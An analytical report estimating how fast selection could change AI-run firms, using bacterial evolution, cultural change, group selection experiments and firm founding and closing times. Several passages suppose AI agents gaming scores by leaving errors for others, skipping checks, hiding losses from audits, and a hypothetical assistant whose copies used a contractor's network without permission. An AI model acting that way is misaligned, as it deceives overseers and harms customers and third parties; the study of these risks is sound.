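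Trading firms come closer to repeated selection. Some hedge funds divide their money among many separate teams and close a team when its losses pass a set limit. If a fund closed the worst quarter of its teams every year and replaced them with copies of the rest, it would go through 1.25 generations in five years. By the measure used earlier for selection rounds, keeping the best three quarters adds at most 0.4 bits a year, or about 2 bits in five years. Making a one-in-a-thousand type common takes about 10 bits, so the fund would need around 24 years even if bad luck played no part in the losses.

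The table counts all newcomers, whether or not they copy an existing organization, so it overstates the number of generations of copying.

| Kind of organization | Replaced per year | Generations in five years | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed North American companies, all exits | 6.9% | 0.35 | Measured |
| Listed companies, bankruptcy and liquidation only | 0.6% | 0.03 | Measured |
| US firms with employees, 2021 | 8.9% | 0.45 | Measured |
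| US establishments, annual count, 2020 | 9.3% | 0.47 | Measured |
| US single-location firms, 2020 | 11.0% | 0.55 | Measured |
| US establishments, quarterly count, 2025–26 | 13.8% | 0.69 | Measured |
| US establishments, weighted by workers | 2.9% | 0.15 | Measured |
| Construction establishments, if all died at the first-year rate | 27% | 1.4 | Measured rate, hypothetical population |
| Trading teams, worst quarter closed each year | 25% | 1.25 | Assumed |
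| Franchise chain growing from 10 to 100 outlets | Growth, no closures | 2.3 | Assumed |
| Franchise chain that has stopped growing | 5% | 0.25 | Rate estimated from branches of larger firms |

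## How quickly do microbes and human cultures evolve?

Bacteria in a laboratory flask can go through as many generations in a day as listed companies do in about 95 years. This speed lets biologists watch evolution as it happens and measure how much a population changes over a known number of generations. Human cultures change more slowly, but they are more like firms because people copy each other imperfectly and change things on purpose.

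### Twelve flasks of bacteria

In February 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski began the Long-Term Evolution Experiment by putting bacteria from one strain of *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*) into 12 flasks. He meant to run it for 2,000 generations, as he recalls in *Revisiting the Design of the Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Escherichia coli*. The bacteria multiply until they use up a small supply of glucose. Each day a researcher moves 1% of the liquid into a flask of fresh food, where the population grows back a hundredfold to about 500 million cells. That takes log₂(100), or about 6.6, doublings, and each doubling is a generation.

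The bacteria reached 2,000 generations in December 1988 and 50,000 in February 2010, according to Michigan State University's *Evolution in Action*. They had reached 82,000 when the experiment moved back to the university in 2025, according to the university's *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU* (2025).

Every 500 generations the team freezes a sample of each population. The cells survive freezing, so researchers can thaw bacteria from different years and make them compete in the same flask. They count both types before and after, and define fitness as the ratio of the two growth rates. If the evolved bacteria double 1.26 times for every doubling of their ancestors, their fitness is 1.26. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, give a curve that fits the average across populations:

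w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.0950

Here w is fitness relative to the ancestor and t is the number of generations. The curve gives a fitness of 1.26 after 2,000 generations, 1.46 after 10,000 and 1.70 after 50,000. More than a third of the gain over 50,000 generations therefore came in the first 2,000.

The spread formula uses an advantage s, so these figures need converting first. In the time an ancestor cell takes to double once, leaving two descendants, a cell with a fitness of 1.70 leaves 2^1.70, or about 3.2. That is 62% more, so s is 0.62. Even 50,000 generations of selection produced a smaller advantage than the doubling in the earlier table of spread times.

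Lenski reports an average of about 3.7 sweeps, in which a helpful mutation spreads through the whole population, per population in the first 2,000 generations, or one every 540 generations. If the 26% gain came from 3.7 equal sweeps, each raised fitness by about 6%, which gives an advantage s of about 4.5%. At that advantage, a mutation needs around 350 generations to go from one cell in five million (the number left after each daily transfer) to half the population. This roughly agrees with the observed 540 generations, which also include the wait for the mutation and its spread through the other half.

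Progress slowed for two reasons, which Lenski and colleagues included in a model of the experiment. Helpful mutations add less to bacteria that are already fit, and lineages with different helpful mutations slow each other's spread. But the team ran more than 1,100 competitions with samples from nine of the populations and found that average fitness still rose by 5.1% between 40,000 and 60,000 generations. The curve above predicted 3.9%, while a rival model in which fitness has a ceiling predicted 1.3%.

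Fitness in these tests means success against rivals in the same flask. *The stagnation paradox* stresses that the evolved bacteria produce fewer cells than their ancestor when each grows alone. Similarly, a type of firm could spread by taking customers from rivals without making the market as a whole more productive.

In one flask, two lineages have coexisted for tens of thousands of generations without either displacing the other. Several populations also evolved higher mutation rates, which helped them gain fitness faster.

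### A new food source after 31,000 generations

The flasks also contain citrate, which helps the bacteria absorb iron but which *E. coli* normally can't eat when oxygen is present. In 2003, after about 31,000 generations, bacteria in one flask began to feed on it. With a plentiful food source to themselves, they multiplied until the liquid turned cloudy. By 75,000 generations, none of the other 11 populations had acquired the ability.

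Leon, D'Alton and colleagues write in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (2018) that it is unclear why the change took so long and why it happened only once. If a generation lasts seven years, as it does for US business establishments, 31,000 generations would take about 217,000 years.

### Resistance within days

Bacteria can change much faster when only a few survive. *In Vitro Resistance-Predicting Studies and In Vitro Resistance-Related Parameters* describes a 120 by 60 cm dish that Michael Baym and colleagues introduced in 2016. The dish has several zones, each with more antibiotic than the last, under a soft layer in which bacteria can swim. The bacteria start in a zone without the drug. When they have used up the food there, only resistant mutants can move into the next zone, where food remains. Baym's team used trimethoprim, according to *Spatial structure*, a review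 of microbial evolution.

*Beta-lactamase dependent and independent evolutionary paths to high-level ampicillin resistance* describes a later experiment of the same kind with ampicillin. The lowest dose, 4.8 micrograms per millilitre, was twice the dose that stopped the original strain from growing, and each step raised it fivefold. The bacteria reached the highest dose, 600 micrograms, within nine days. Some samples tolerated more than 1,000 micrograms, over 400 times the original limit, and in a repeat experiment some tolerated up to 5,000. This probably took far fewer generations than Lenski's bacteria needed to start using citrate. Even if the ampicillin-resistant bacteria divided every 20 minutes, about as fast as *E. coli* can in rich food, nine days would allow only about 650 generations.

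Other experiments alternate between killing and regrowth. *Laboratory Evolution of Antimicrobial Resistance in Bacteria to Develop Rational Treatment Strategies* describes one in which researchers repeatedly treated *E. coli* with high doses of antibiotics and let the survivors multiply. The bacteria's ability to survive certain antibiotics rose 1,000- to 10,000-fold.

Single proteins can improve even faster. In an experiment published in 1994, the molecular biologist Willem Stemmer worked with the gene for beta-lactamase, an enzyme that breaks down antibiotics. He cut up many mutated copies of the gene, let the pieces join in new combinations, put the results into bacteria and kept those that survived the highest dose of the antibiotic cefotaxime. After three rounds, and two more in which he mixed in the original gene to remove useless mutations, the bacteria tolerated 32,000 times the original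 dose. Methods that added mutations without shuffling them had achieved a 16-fold increase. Shuffling is a form of the mixing MacKay modelled, and it worked here even though the parts of a protein depend on each other.

### Why the speeds differ so much

*mSphere of Influence* summarizes the speed of adaptation as depending on the size of the population and how much the available mutations help. A large population is more likely to already contain a useful variant. Suppose one cell in a million carries a mutation that protects it from a drug. A flask of 500 million cells then holds about 500 protected cells before the drug is added. A population of 1,000 firms has about one chance in 1,000 of containing a type that rare.

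How fast the mutation then spreads depends on the strength of selection. If the drug kills every cell without the mutation, the 500 survivors can refill the flask in about 20 doublings, or three days at the pace of Lenski's experiment. If the mutation instead gives the 4.5% advantage estimated above, it takes about 310 generations, or 47 days, just to reach half the population.

Speed also depends on whether each partial improvement is useful. On the giant plate, bacteria that tolerate slightly more of the drug reach fresh food, so selection favors every step. When a trait needs several changes before it works, selection doesn't favor the early ones. Citrate use may have been such a trait, since Leon and colleagues think earlier events, which biologists do not fully understand, helped make it possible.

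Stemmer's method combined all three advantages. He created the variants himself, selected very strongly and raised the dose to reward each gain. Keeping the best variant out of a million supplies up to 20 bits of information per round, compared with 3.3 bits for keeping the best tenth. An owner who could design and test a million versions of a firm's software each round would have a similar advantage, but only for traits that a quick, reliable test can measure.

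### Units for the speed of change

To compare bacteria, birds and tools, researchers need a common unit. One is the darwin, which measures change per unit of time:

rate in darwins = ln(x₂ ÷ x₁) ÷ t

Here x₁ and x₂ are the average values of a trait at the start and the end, and t is the time between them in millions of years. If the average blade made in a region lengthens from 100 to 102 mm in a year, the rate is 0.0198 ÷ 0.000001, or about 19,800 darwins. The number is large because the calculation extrapolates one year's change to a million years.

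The other unit, the haldane, is the change in the average per generation, expressed in standard deviations (a measure of how much individuals differ from each other). If the standard deviation of profit margins among firms is 5 percentage points and the average margin rises by 2 points in four generations, the rate is 2 ÷ 5 ÷ 4, or 0.1 haldanes.

Haldanes measure change in standard deviations per generation. This is closer to how selection works, because selection acts on differences between individuals. But the result depends on generation length, which is hard to define for anything that doesn't descend from parents.

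### Arrowheads against animals

Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, used darwins for this reason and because archaeologists often don't report standard deviations. He collected 573 rates of change for measurements of past technologies, including arrowheads, pots, tobacco pipes and houses. He compared them with 503 rates for the body measurements of living and fossil animals, leaving out laboratory experiments.

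The technologies changed at an average of 4,709 darwins and the animals at 3,187. These averages are misleading because change appears slower when it is measured over a longer period. Increases and decreases cancel out over time, and traits such as body size can't keep growing at the same pace. Perreault therefore estimated how the measured rate falls as the period lengthens for each group, then compared the two groups over equal periods.

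Over about a month, technologies and animals both change by about 1%. Over one year, the typical rates are 21,989 darwins for technologies and 14,707 for animals, so technologies change 1.5 times as fast. Over 1,000 years, the rates are 348.5 and 60.85 darwins, so technologies change 5.7 times as fast. A typical measurement of a tool or pot changes by 42% in that time, while one of an animal changes by 6%.

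Perreault gives two reasons to expect culture to evolve faster. People deliberately modify what they have learned before passing it on, and they learn from people other than their parents. Both reasons also apply to firms, which can copy a competitor's pricing without descending from that competitor. But conformity and the punishment of unusual behaviour can slow change. Japanese swordsmiths, for example, followed essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years.

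Perreault may also have underestimated the fastest changes, since archaeologists can't easily tell a rapid change in tools from the arrival of a different people. He adds that his findings may not extend to institutions or social norms, which are closer than arrowhead widths to what makes up a firm.

### Pop songs against finches

In 2020 Ben Lambert, Armand Leroi and colleagues reported that modern culture, by contrast, changed at about the same pace as animals that biologists had studied because they evolve quickly. The animals included Darwin's finches, two moths and a snail. According to Scientific American's *Pop Culture’s Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution*, the team studied 17,094 songs from the US charts between 1960 and 2010, 2,210 car models, 2,203 novels from the 19th century and 170,577 articles from a medical journal. For each group they tracked many traits, such as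 loud guitars in songs and engine power in cars, and compared the rates of change with those of the animals in haldanes.

Leroi's explanation is that people like what is familiar. Guitar rock goes out of fashion, comes back and goes out again, so the average changes little over decades even though individual songs come and go.

Perreault objected to the choice of animals. He told Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020) that the animals have generations of around a year, and that the fair comparison is with a species whose generations are as long as ours. By that standard, a culture that evolves as fast as moths do is evolving very fast. When he assumed human generations of 20 years, culture evolved faster than biology over every period in his own data.

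Leroi agreed that even the slowest cultural products evolve faster than human biology. But he regards the songs that a song inspires as its offspring, which makes a generation about one year. For example, if some trait of songs shifts by half a standard deviation in ten years, the rate is 0.05 haldanes with one-year generations but 1 haldane with 20-year generations.

The researchers had no data on computers or phones, which Leroi expects to evolve far faster than animals. *Five decades of US, UK, German and Dutch music charts* (2019) concluded that cultural processes are speeding up. That need not contradict Leroi, because songs could replace each other faster without the music itself changing faster. Similarly, high turnover among firms would produce little change if new firms resemble the ones they replace.

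### Paper planes in the laboratory

Some psychologists have imitated cultural generations in the laboratory. In 2008 Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen asked volunteers to build either a paper plane that would fly as far as possible or a tall tower of spaghetti and modelling clay. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* reports that the volunteers worked in groups of four, and that the experimenters repeatedly replaced one member with a newcomer who could learn from the others. *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* reports that both planes and towers improved over about ten such "generations", although each person had the same amount of time.

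The improvement may not all come from copying. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* points out that most people have made paper planes before and can copy one by looking at the folds. Much of what makes a firm successful is harder to see.

Later experiments explored which conditions help designs improve. According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, improvement is more likely when people can teach or talk to each other, because this makes copying more accurate. Designs can improve without anyone understanding why they work, as long as people copy the successful ones. Owners of AI-run firms could therefore improve them by copying the most profitable ones, even if nobody knew what made those firms profitable.

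The effect of group size is less clear. In one experiment, chains in which five newcomers could each learn from five people did much better than chains in which one newcomer learned from one person. But in a large experiment with paper planes, Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019) found that the smallest populations improved most (*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*).

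All these chains involve objects that one person can make, but many of a firm's practices require several people to agree. *Cultural evolution in the laboratory* describes two experiments in which a group's shared policy evolved. Selection among whole groups is a separate process and may take a different number of rounds.

### Which comparisons with firms are fair

Bacteria differ from firms most in their numbers and in how accurately they copy themselves. One of Lenski's flasks holds about 90 times as many cells as the United States has firms with 1 to 499 employees. After 2,000 generations, his bacteria had picked up about 7.5 mutations on average, or one per 270 generations. A human firm that opened a copy of itself would change far more in a single generation. AI-run firms could copy themselves far more accurately than human firms, but there would still be far fewer of them than bacteria.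 The spread formula applies to both bacteria and firms that copy accurately, but the calendar time and the likely size of the advantage differ.

Lenski's experiment is a poor guide to how quickly AI-run firms could acquire new abilities. The bacteria had to wait for chance mutations before they could eat citrate, whereas people or AI agents can design new abilities for firms. The rate at which fitness rose over the first 2,000 generations is equally hard to apply to firms. It was about 0.01% per generation, so ten generations would add 0.1%, which nobody would notice in a firm's accounts.

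Like the microbes on the giant plate, firms do face single tests that remove nearly all of them. If an automatic audit closed 99% of the firms that hide losses, and owners then copied the survivors, the next audit would catch almost none of the copies, provided the survivors had better methods and not just better luck.

The laboratory chains come closest to firms in having few participants who make deliberate changes. They also improved within about ten generations, the number Yudkowsky allowed for corporations. However, people can judge a paper plane within seconds of throwing it, while a firm's results take much longer to interpret.

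In the table, a fitness gain of 26% means a fitness of 1.26 relative to the ancestor.

| System | Generation time | Generations observed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* in glucose flasks | About 3.6 hours | 82,000 so far | Fitness up 26% after 2,000 generations, 46% after 10,000 and 70% after 50,000 (fitted curve) |
| *E. coli* gaining the ability to eat citrate | About 3.6 hours | About 31,000 | New food source in one of 12 populations |
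| *E. coli* on a giant ampicillin plate | At least 20 minutes (assumed) | At most about 650 in nine days (estimated) | Tolerated dose up more than 400-fold |
| Beta-lactamase gene with shuffling | One laboratory round | 5 rounds | Tolerated dose up 32,000-fold |
| Past human technologies | 20 years (assumed) | 50 in 1,000 years | Typical measurement changes by 42% |
| Animals in the wild and in the fossil record | Varies by species | Varies by species | Typical measurement changes by 6% in 1,000 years |
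| Pop songs, 1960–2010 | About 1 year (assumed) | About 50 | Traits change about as fast as those of quickly evolving animals |
| Paper planes and spaghetti towers | Minutes | About 10 | Planes fly further and towers get taller |

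## How many rounds has selection among whole groups needed?

People and AI agents can do well while their firm does badly. A salesperson may earn a bonus by promising something the engineers can't build, and an AI agent may raise its own score by leaving errors for the next agent to find. Selection among firms acts on whole groups, so it may work against behavior that succeeds inside them. Biologists call this group selection and have studied it by choosing which groups of animals produce the next generation.

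### Flour beetles and caged hens

The biologist Michael Wade ran the first group selection experiments in the 1970s. He started each series with 48 populations of 16 flour beetles, let them breed for 37 days and counted the adults. In one series he divided the largest population into as many new groups of 16 as it could supply, did the same with the next largest, and stopped when he had 48 again. In another he did the same but started with the smallest population. In a comparison series each population supplied its own successor, so beetles competed only within their groups.

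*The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* reports that after nine rounds, or about eleven months, the populations selected for large size averaged 178 beetles and those selected for small size averaged 20. Wade (1976) reported in *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium* that the effect appeared within three or four rounds. In the comparison series, the average fell from over 200 adults to about 50.

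Nine rounds of choosing the largest groups of flour beetles did not produce populations larger than the original ones. They mostly prevented a decline that selection within the groups would otherwise have caused, since a beetle that eats others' eggs feeds itself but shrinks the population. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects*, a review of livestock breeding, reports that group selection changed population size in both directions, while selecting individual beetles did not work.

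Wade could select strongly for large size because a population of 178 beetles can supply 11 new groups. The largest five or so of the 48 populations were enough to found the next round. A population of 20 can supply only one group, so by the end of selection for small size he had to use nearly all the populations. Strong selection is possible only if each successful unit can supply many copies.

William Muir, an animal scientist at Purdue University, applied the method to hens, which may peck each other to death when they share a cage. A breeder who picks the best individual layers doesn't see how each hen affects her neighbours, and may even favour hens that do well at their neighbours' expense. In an experiment that began in 1982, Muir housed each family of hens with the same father together, nine to a cage, and kept or rejected the family as a whole.

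In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Muir (1996) found that yearly mortality among the selected hens fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, a drop of about 40% per generation. Eggs per hen more than doubled over the experiment, partly because more hens lived to lay them. By the sixth generation, the selected hens died about as often in shared cages as unselected hens did in single cages. However, Muir kept the unselected hens only in single cages, so better care over the years could explain part of the improvement.

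Other researchers have repeated the basic result in many species. Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* describes a review in which Charles Goodnight, a student of Wade, concluded that group selection had been effective in every laboratory experiment. Indiana University's *IU biologist’s landmark research expands understanding of evolution and natural selection* (2026) summarizes a newer review that found 280 studies of selection acting at two or more levels at once. But Wade cowrote that review, and he and his coauthors warn that researchers may not have published studies that found no effect.

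Some group traits take far longer to evolve. In one of the 280 studies, yeast cells evolved into clusters visible to the naked eye after 600 rounds of selection for larger groups. The yeast had to evolve a new kind of body, while Wade and Muir needed fewer than ten rounds because their animals already differed in ways that affected the group.

### Centuries in New Guinea

Without a breeder choosing among them, groups may take much longer to change. In 1995, Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson estimated how quickly a practice that helps a group survive could spread because groups without it die out. They used anthropologists' records of small societies in New Guinea, where neighbouring groups often fought. Between 1.6% and 31.3% of groups disappeared every 25-year generation, depending on the region.

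Groups rarely died out completely. After a defeat, the survivors usually scattered and joined relatives elsewhere, while a successful group grew, split and took over the land. This resembles a bankruptcy in which the employees find jobs at other firms. Soltis, Boyd and Richerson concluded that a single beneficial practice would need at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread.

A simplified calculation gives the same range. Suppose that a tenth of the groups have the practice and never disappear, while a fraction e of the others disappears each generation. Copies of randomly chosen surviving groups replace them. The odds of the practice then grow by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − e) per generation, and the earlier spread formula becomes:

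generations = ln(81) ÷ −ln(1 − e)

Here 81 is the factor by which the odds grow as the practice goes from a tenth of the groups to nine tenths. If e is 10%, the formula gives about 42 generations, or 1,040 years. If e is 20%, it gives about 20 generations, or 490 years.

These assumptions favour selection. They are that the practice protects a group completely, that every new group inherits it perfectly, and that no group forgets it. Real groups also disappear because of disease, bad luck or stronger neighbours, so the practice would spread more slowly. But groups can also copy a successful neighbour without any group dying out, which would speed up the spread.

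The formula works for any length of period, so the same calculation covers faster extinction rates:

| Groups without the practice that disappear | Periods to go from 10% to 90% | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% per 25 years | 42 | 1,040 years |
| 20% per 25 years | 20 | 490 years |
| 31.3% per 25 years | 12 | 290 years |
| 10% per year | 42 | 42 years |
| 10% per month | 42 | 3.5 years |
| 50% per month | 6 | 6 months |

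If the practice starts in one group in 1,000 instead of one in ten, the times roughly double.

To go from 10% to 90%, selection has to replace only about twice as many groups as the population contains, or about two generations of groups. This takes centuries in New Guinea, as the table shows, because groups there last so long.

Listed companies fail about as rarely as groups in New Guinea disappear. Bankruptcies and liquidations remove roughly 0.6% of listed North American companies a year, or about 13% over 25 years. If they removed only companies that lacked some useful practice, the practice would still take between 700 and 800 years to spread from 10% to 90% of companies.

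### Why groups have to come and go quickly

Many biologists doubt that group selection matters much in nature, partly because it is slow. According to lecture slides from the University of Utah, individuals are replaced every generation, but a group often lasts for many. Migrants also make groups more alike, which leaves fewer differences for selection to act on. But according to the same slides, flour beetles responded to group selection more strongly than the models predicted, and the argument against group selection depends on a hidden assumption about how genes work.

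A useful practice can therefore disappear inside groups faster than selection among groups can spread it. Suppose that AI-run firms that check every invoice make fewer costly mistakes. Each month, a fraction m of these firms stops checking, because agents that skip the check finish sooner. Firms that don't check close more often than the others, by a fraction e per month, and copies of surviving firms replace them. The share p of firms that check then changes at the rate:

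dp/dt = ep(1 − p) − mp

The first term is the gain from selection among firms, and the second is the loss inside them. If the extra closure rate e is larger than the loss rate m, the share of firms with the practice settles at 1 − m/e. If e is smaller than m, the practice dies out, however useful it is. With m at 1% a month, an extra closure rate of 4% keeps the practice in 75% of firms, while a rate of 0.5% is too low to preserve it.

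This is the time-scale condition of group selection, which requires groups to be founded and lost fast enough compared with the change inside them. Copying errors cause a similar loss, but only when someone founds a firm, while change inside a firm continues for as long as it stays open. If a practice has a 1% chance of disappearing each month, it has an 11% chance of disappearing within a year and an 82% chance within 14.4 years, the average life of a listed company. Wade met the condition by replacing every group after 37 days, about as long as the beetles need to grow up.

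According to *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups*, a study of Japanese quail, group selection is most effective when groups are small, exchange few migrants and consist of close relatives, and when no member of a failed group joins a new one. The study says these conditions seem so rare that most biologists consider group selection an unlikely way for cooperation to evolve.

Human groups may come closer to meeting the conditions, because culture can keep groups different even when people move between them. A newcomer who hides mistakes gets into trouble at a company where everyone reports them, and one who reports mistakes gets into trouble where everyone hides them. This pushes newcomers to adopt their company's habits, so the two companies stay different and selection can act on the difference. Fast change within a group then helps group selection, as long as it restores the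 group's habits faster than newcomers dilute them.

### Hanson's case that failure keeps company cultures fit

The economist Robin Hanson (2025) argues that firms' cultures, meaning their ways of doing things, improve on average only because bad firms die and new firms copy better ones. He holds that cultures change constantly for reasons unrelated to what helps the firm, which he calls drift, and that most of these changes are for the worse. Chief executives try to correct this with programmes that take about five years, and they admit that about two thirds of these fail.

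He thinks whole societies lack this discipline. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, he says that a few centuries ago the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, living close to starvation and exposed to disease and invasion. Those that made too many mistakes lost out. Today there are only a few large cultures, which seldom die because they are rich and rarely at war. They can therefore drift a long way before selection corrects them.

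The evidence for Hanson's claim about firms is mixed. He says that most firms die within about five years, but in US data about half of new businesses last that long. If cultures decayed steadily, older companies should also be more likely to disappear, yet Daepp and colleagues found that the risk for listed companies is roughly the same at any age. Hanson could reply that cultures go bad at random moments instead of wearing out. But then it would be hard to tell whether a firm failed because its culture went bad or because its market changed.

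A stronger objection is that dysfunctional cultures can spread even as they destroy their companies. This is because, as *Selection pressures on company behaviour* (2018) points out, people tend to recreate the culture they are used to, including faults they never noticed. The essay compares these cultures to animals that have many offspring, most of which die.

Frequent deaths keep firms' cultures healthy only if the firms that die sooner also leave fewer successors. Suppose a healthy firm lasts 20 years and its former employees then start one similar firm, while a dysfunctional firm lasts five years and its former employees then start two. If there is one of each at first, after 20 years there will be one healthy firm and 16 dysfunctional ones.

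AI-run firms could have the same problem. An owner who copies the units with the highest sales in their first month may favour units that win customers with promises they can't keep. By the time customers ask for refunds, the owner may have copied those units many times.

In *The End of Culture*, Hanson suggests that letting capitalism run everything would solve cultural drift, and that the problem might disappear soon after AIs replace humans throughout the economy. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, an essay written after an interview with him, argues that AI doesn't solve the underlying problem and might make it worse, unless innovation produces better ways to govern.

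Selection among AI-run firms depends heavily on how much they differ. If thousands of them use the same few models, closing a firm removes its instructions and records, but its rivals keep using the same model. A harmful habit that comes from the model would spread or disappear along with the model. Selection among the companies that develop leading models would be slow because, like Hanson's large societies, they are few.

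### What carries over to AI-run firms

The experiments with beetles and hens suggest that an owner who selects strongly among whole firms could change an existing trait considerably in fewer than ten rounds. But a firm's results are harder to judge than those in the experiments, where Wade only had to count beetles and Muir only had to count dead hens.

Strong selection would be easier with AI-run firms than with beetles. Wade needed several parent populations because each could supply only a limited number of beetles, but an owner can copy a single firm's files any number of times. Keeping only the best of 48 firms provides up to 5.6 bits, compared with about 3.3 for keeping the best five, but it removes all the variety among them in one round.

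Owners could also slow change inside firms by saving a successful firm's instructions and restoring them every week, which no manager can do with human habits. In the invoice example, this would bring m close to zero, so even weak selection could preserve the practice. But restoring the files would also erase whatever the agents had learned since, so owners who want their agents to keep learning will have to accept some drift.

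Whether owners select individual agents or whole teams matters as much as the number of rounds. If they replace agents based on individual results, they may end up with agents that look good at their colleagues' expense, just as a breeder who selects individual hens may end up with aggressive ones. Replacing whole teams based on team results avoids this problem within the team, but it doesn't protect people outside it, because a firm that profits by cheating its customers would look like a success.

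If owners leave selection to the market, New Guinea is the better comparison. Few firms would close because of any particular trait, and founders might copy others for unrelated reasons. Even if AI-run firms without a useful practice closed at a rate of 10% a year, about the current turnover rate for all US firms, the practice would take 42 years to spread from 10% of firms to 90%.

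## How quickly could an AI-run firm be founded, copied and closed?

Selection among whole groups preserves a useful practice only if groups come and go faster than the practice disappears inside them. For AI-run firms, that speed depends on the cycle time, which runs from the founding of a unit to the founding of a copy that someone chose to make because of the unit's results. An owner first copies the agents and their records and finds computers to run them on. The owner may then have to register a company, open bank and payment accounts and find customers. The unit is then tested, and someone decides whether to copy it.

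A team of agents inside one owner's systems, such as a team that answers refund requests, skips most of these steps. A venture with its own product, such as an app that an existing company sells under a new name, needs customers but can use the company's legal status and bank account. A separate company must complete every step.

### Copying the agents and finding computers

An AI-run firm's files can be copied in minutes. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit connection transfers in about 13 minutes. Ten gigabytes of instructions and records take eight seconds. Most owners don't copy the model, because they rent access to it from a developer. Luna, an AI agent that manages a shop in San Francisco, told Sherwood News that it is a Claude model from Anthropic and runs on the internal systems of Andon Labs, the start-up behind the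 shop. A second shop could use the same systems with new instructions.

But a copied firm can inherit every file and still not do what made its parent successful, because its agents may not consult the files or may be unable to process them all at once. Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but someone first had to remind it of a staff policy it had written itself, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a 2025 trial in which an agent ran a small office shop, the agent had to keep notes because the shop's full history was longer than the text the model could process at once.

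Renting computing capacity takes minutes if the provider has some to spare, but building it takes much longer. Elon Musk's company xAI was unusually fast when it built its first Colossus data centre, with 100,000 chips, in 122 days in 2024.

### Registration, banks and payments

Companies House, the British register, approves most online applications within about a day. Delaware, where many American companies incorporate, will process the papers within an hour or two for an extra fee. The Internal Revenue Service then issues a tax number online within minutes. AI agents could fill in the forms, but that would save little time.

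The law still requires people to be involved, however. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib note in *How to Count AIs* (2026) that Delaware requires company directors to be natural persons. British companies need at least one human director, and since November 2025 new directors have had to prove their identity. The Internal Revenue Service issues only one tax number per day to each person responsible for a company, so one person would need about 2,700 years to obtain numbers for a million companies.

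Banks have to check who owns and controls a new company, which can take from a day to several weeks. Stripe, a payment company, often lets a new business accept cards on the day it signs up, but usually holds the first payout for 7 to 14 days after the first sale. Faster paperwork would not shorten this wait, which gives Stripe time to notice fraud. If AI agents opened thousands of companies a day, payment companies might well lengthen the wait.

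A business with premises takes far more to set up. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, the agent that Andon Labs put in charge of a Stockholm café had to deal with food registration, the landlord's approval and a $13,000 deposit.

### Closing a unit

An owner can shut down an agent team in minutes, but closing a company takes months. A British company can ask to leave the register only if it hasn't traded for three months. Companies House then publishes a notice and waits at least two months so that creditors can object. In Delaware, a dissolved company continues to exist for three years to handle lawsuits. If a company can't pay its debts, liquidation often takes more than a year.

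These delays don't have to lengthen the cycle, because the owner can reuse the computing capacity as soon as the company stops trading. Long contracts are a bigger obstacle. The founders of Andon Labs signed a three-year lease for Luna's shop at $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). If they had closed the shop after three months, they would still have owed $247,500 in rent, unless the landlord released them or they found another tenant.

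Slow closure also protects people whom a firm has harmed. Arbel and colleagues imagine a household in 2030 whose AI assistant starts 17 copies of itself to improve the internet connection. The copies consult agents from other developers and finish the job in twenty minutes. Three months later, the FBI asks who used a defence contractor's network without permission, but some of the agents no longer exist.

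### Adding up the cycle

The table gives low, middle and high estimates in days. Those for registration and payment access are roughly based on the official and commercial times above. The others are guesses, including the length of the test, which could be much longer because of luck. The decision takes no time if software makes it, and days or weeks if a person has to approve each copy.

| Step | Agent team | Venture with its own product | Separate company |
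|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and adapting | 0 / 0 / 1 | 1 / 2 / 30 | 1 / 2 / 90 |
| Computing capacity | 0 / 0 / 7 | 0 / 0 / 7 | 0 / 0 / 7 |
| Registration | None | None | 1 / 3 / 14 |
| Bank and payment access | None | 0 / 1 / 7 | 1 / 14 / 60 |
| First work or first customers | 0 / 1 / 3 | 1 / 14 / 60 | 1 / 30 / 90 |
| Test | 1 hour / 7 / 30 | 7 / 60 / 180 | 30 / 180 / 730 |
| Decision to copy | 0 / 1 / 7 | 0 / 7 / 30 | 0 / 14 / 60 |
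| **Cycle time** | **1 hour / 9 / 48** | **9 / 84 / 314** | **34 / 243 / 1,051** |

Under the middle estimates, agent teams could go through about 40 cycles a year, ventures four and separate companies one and a half. The totals assume that each step starts only after the previous one ends, so owners could save some time by looking for customers while the bank checks their papers.

In the middle estimate for a separate company, finding customers and running the test take 210 of the 243 days. If AI cut the time for copying, registration and bank access to zero, the cycle would still take 224 days, only 8% less. AI would shorten the cycle far more if it found customers faster, or if owners selected agent teams instead of companies.

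### What AI-run businesses have done so far

The best-known AI-run businesses have started quickly, but none has clearly completed a cycle, in which someone copies a business because it did well.

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose the products and set the prices, while Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves and acted as the wholesaler. The shop lost money, partly because the agent sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. It also offered discounts to Anthropic staff, who were nearly all of its customers. When an employee pointed this out, the agent announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

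Later in 2025 the team switched to newer models, gave Claudius better tools and made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. In its second report on *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic wrote that weeks with losses had largely disappeared. People achieved this by changing a business that was already running, without any selection among shops. Claudius still needed what Anthropic called "a great deal of human support". Staff approved its purchases, delivered goods and stepped in when customers tricked it.

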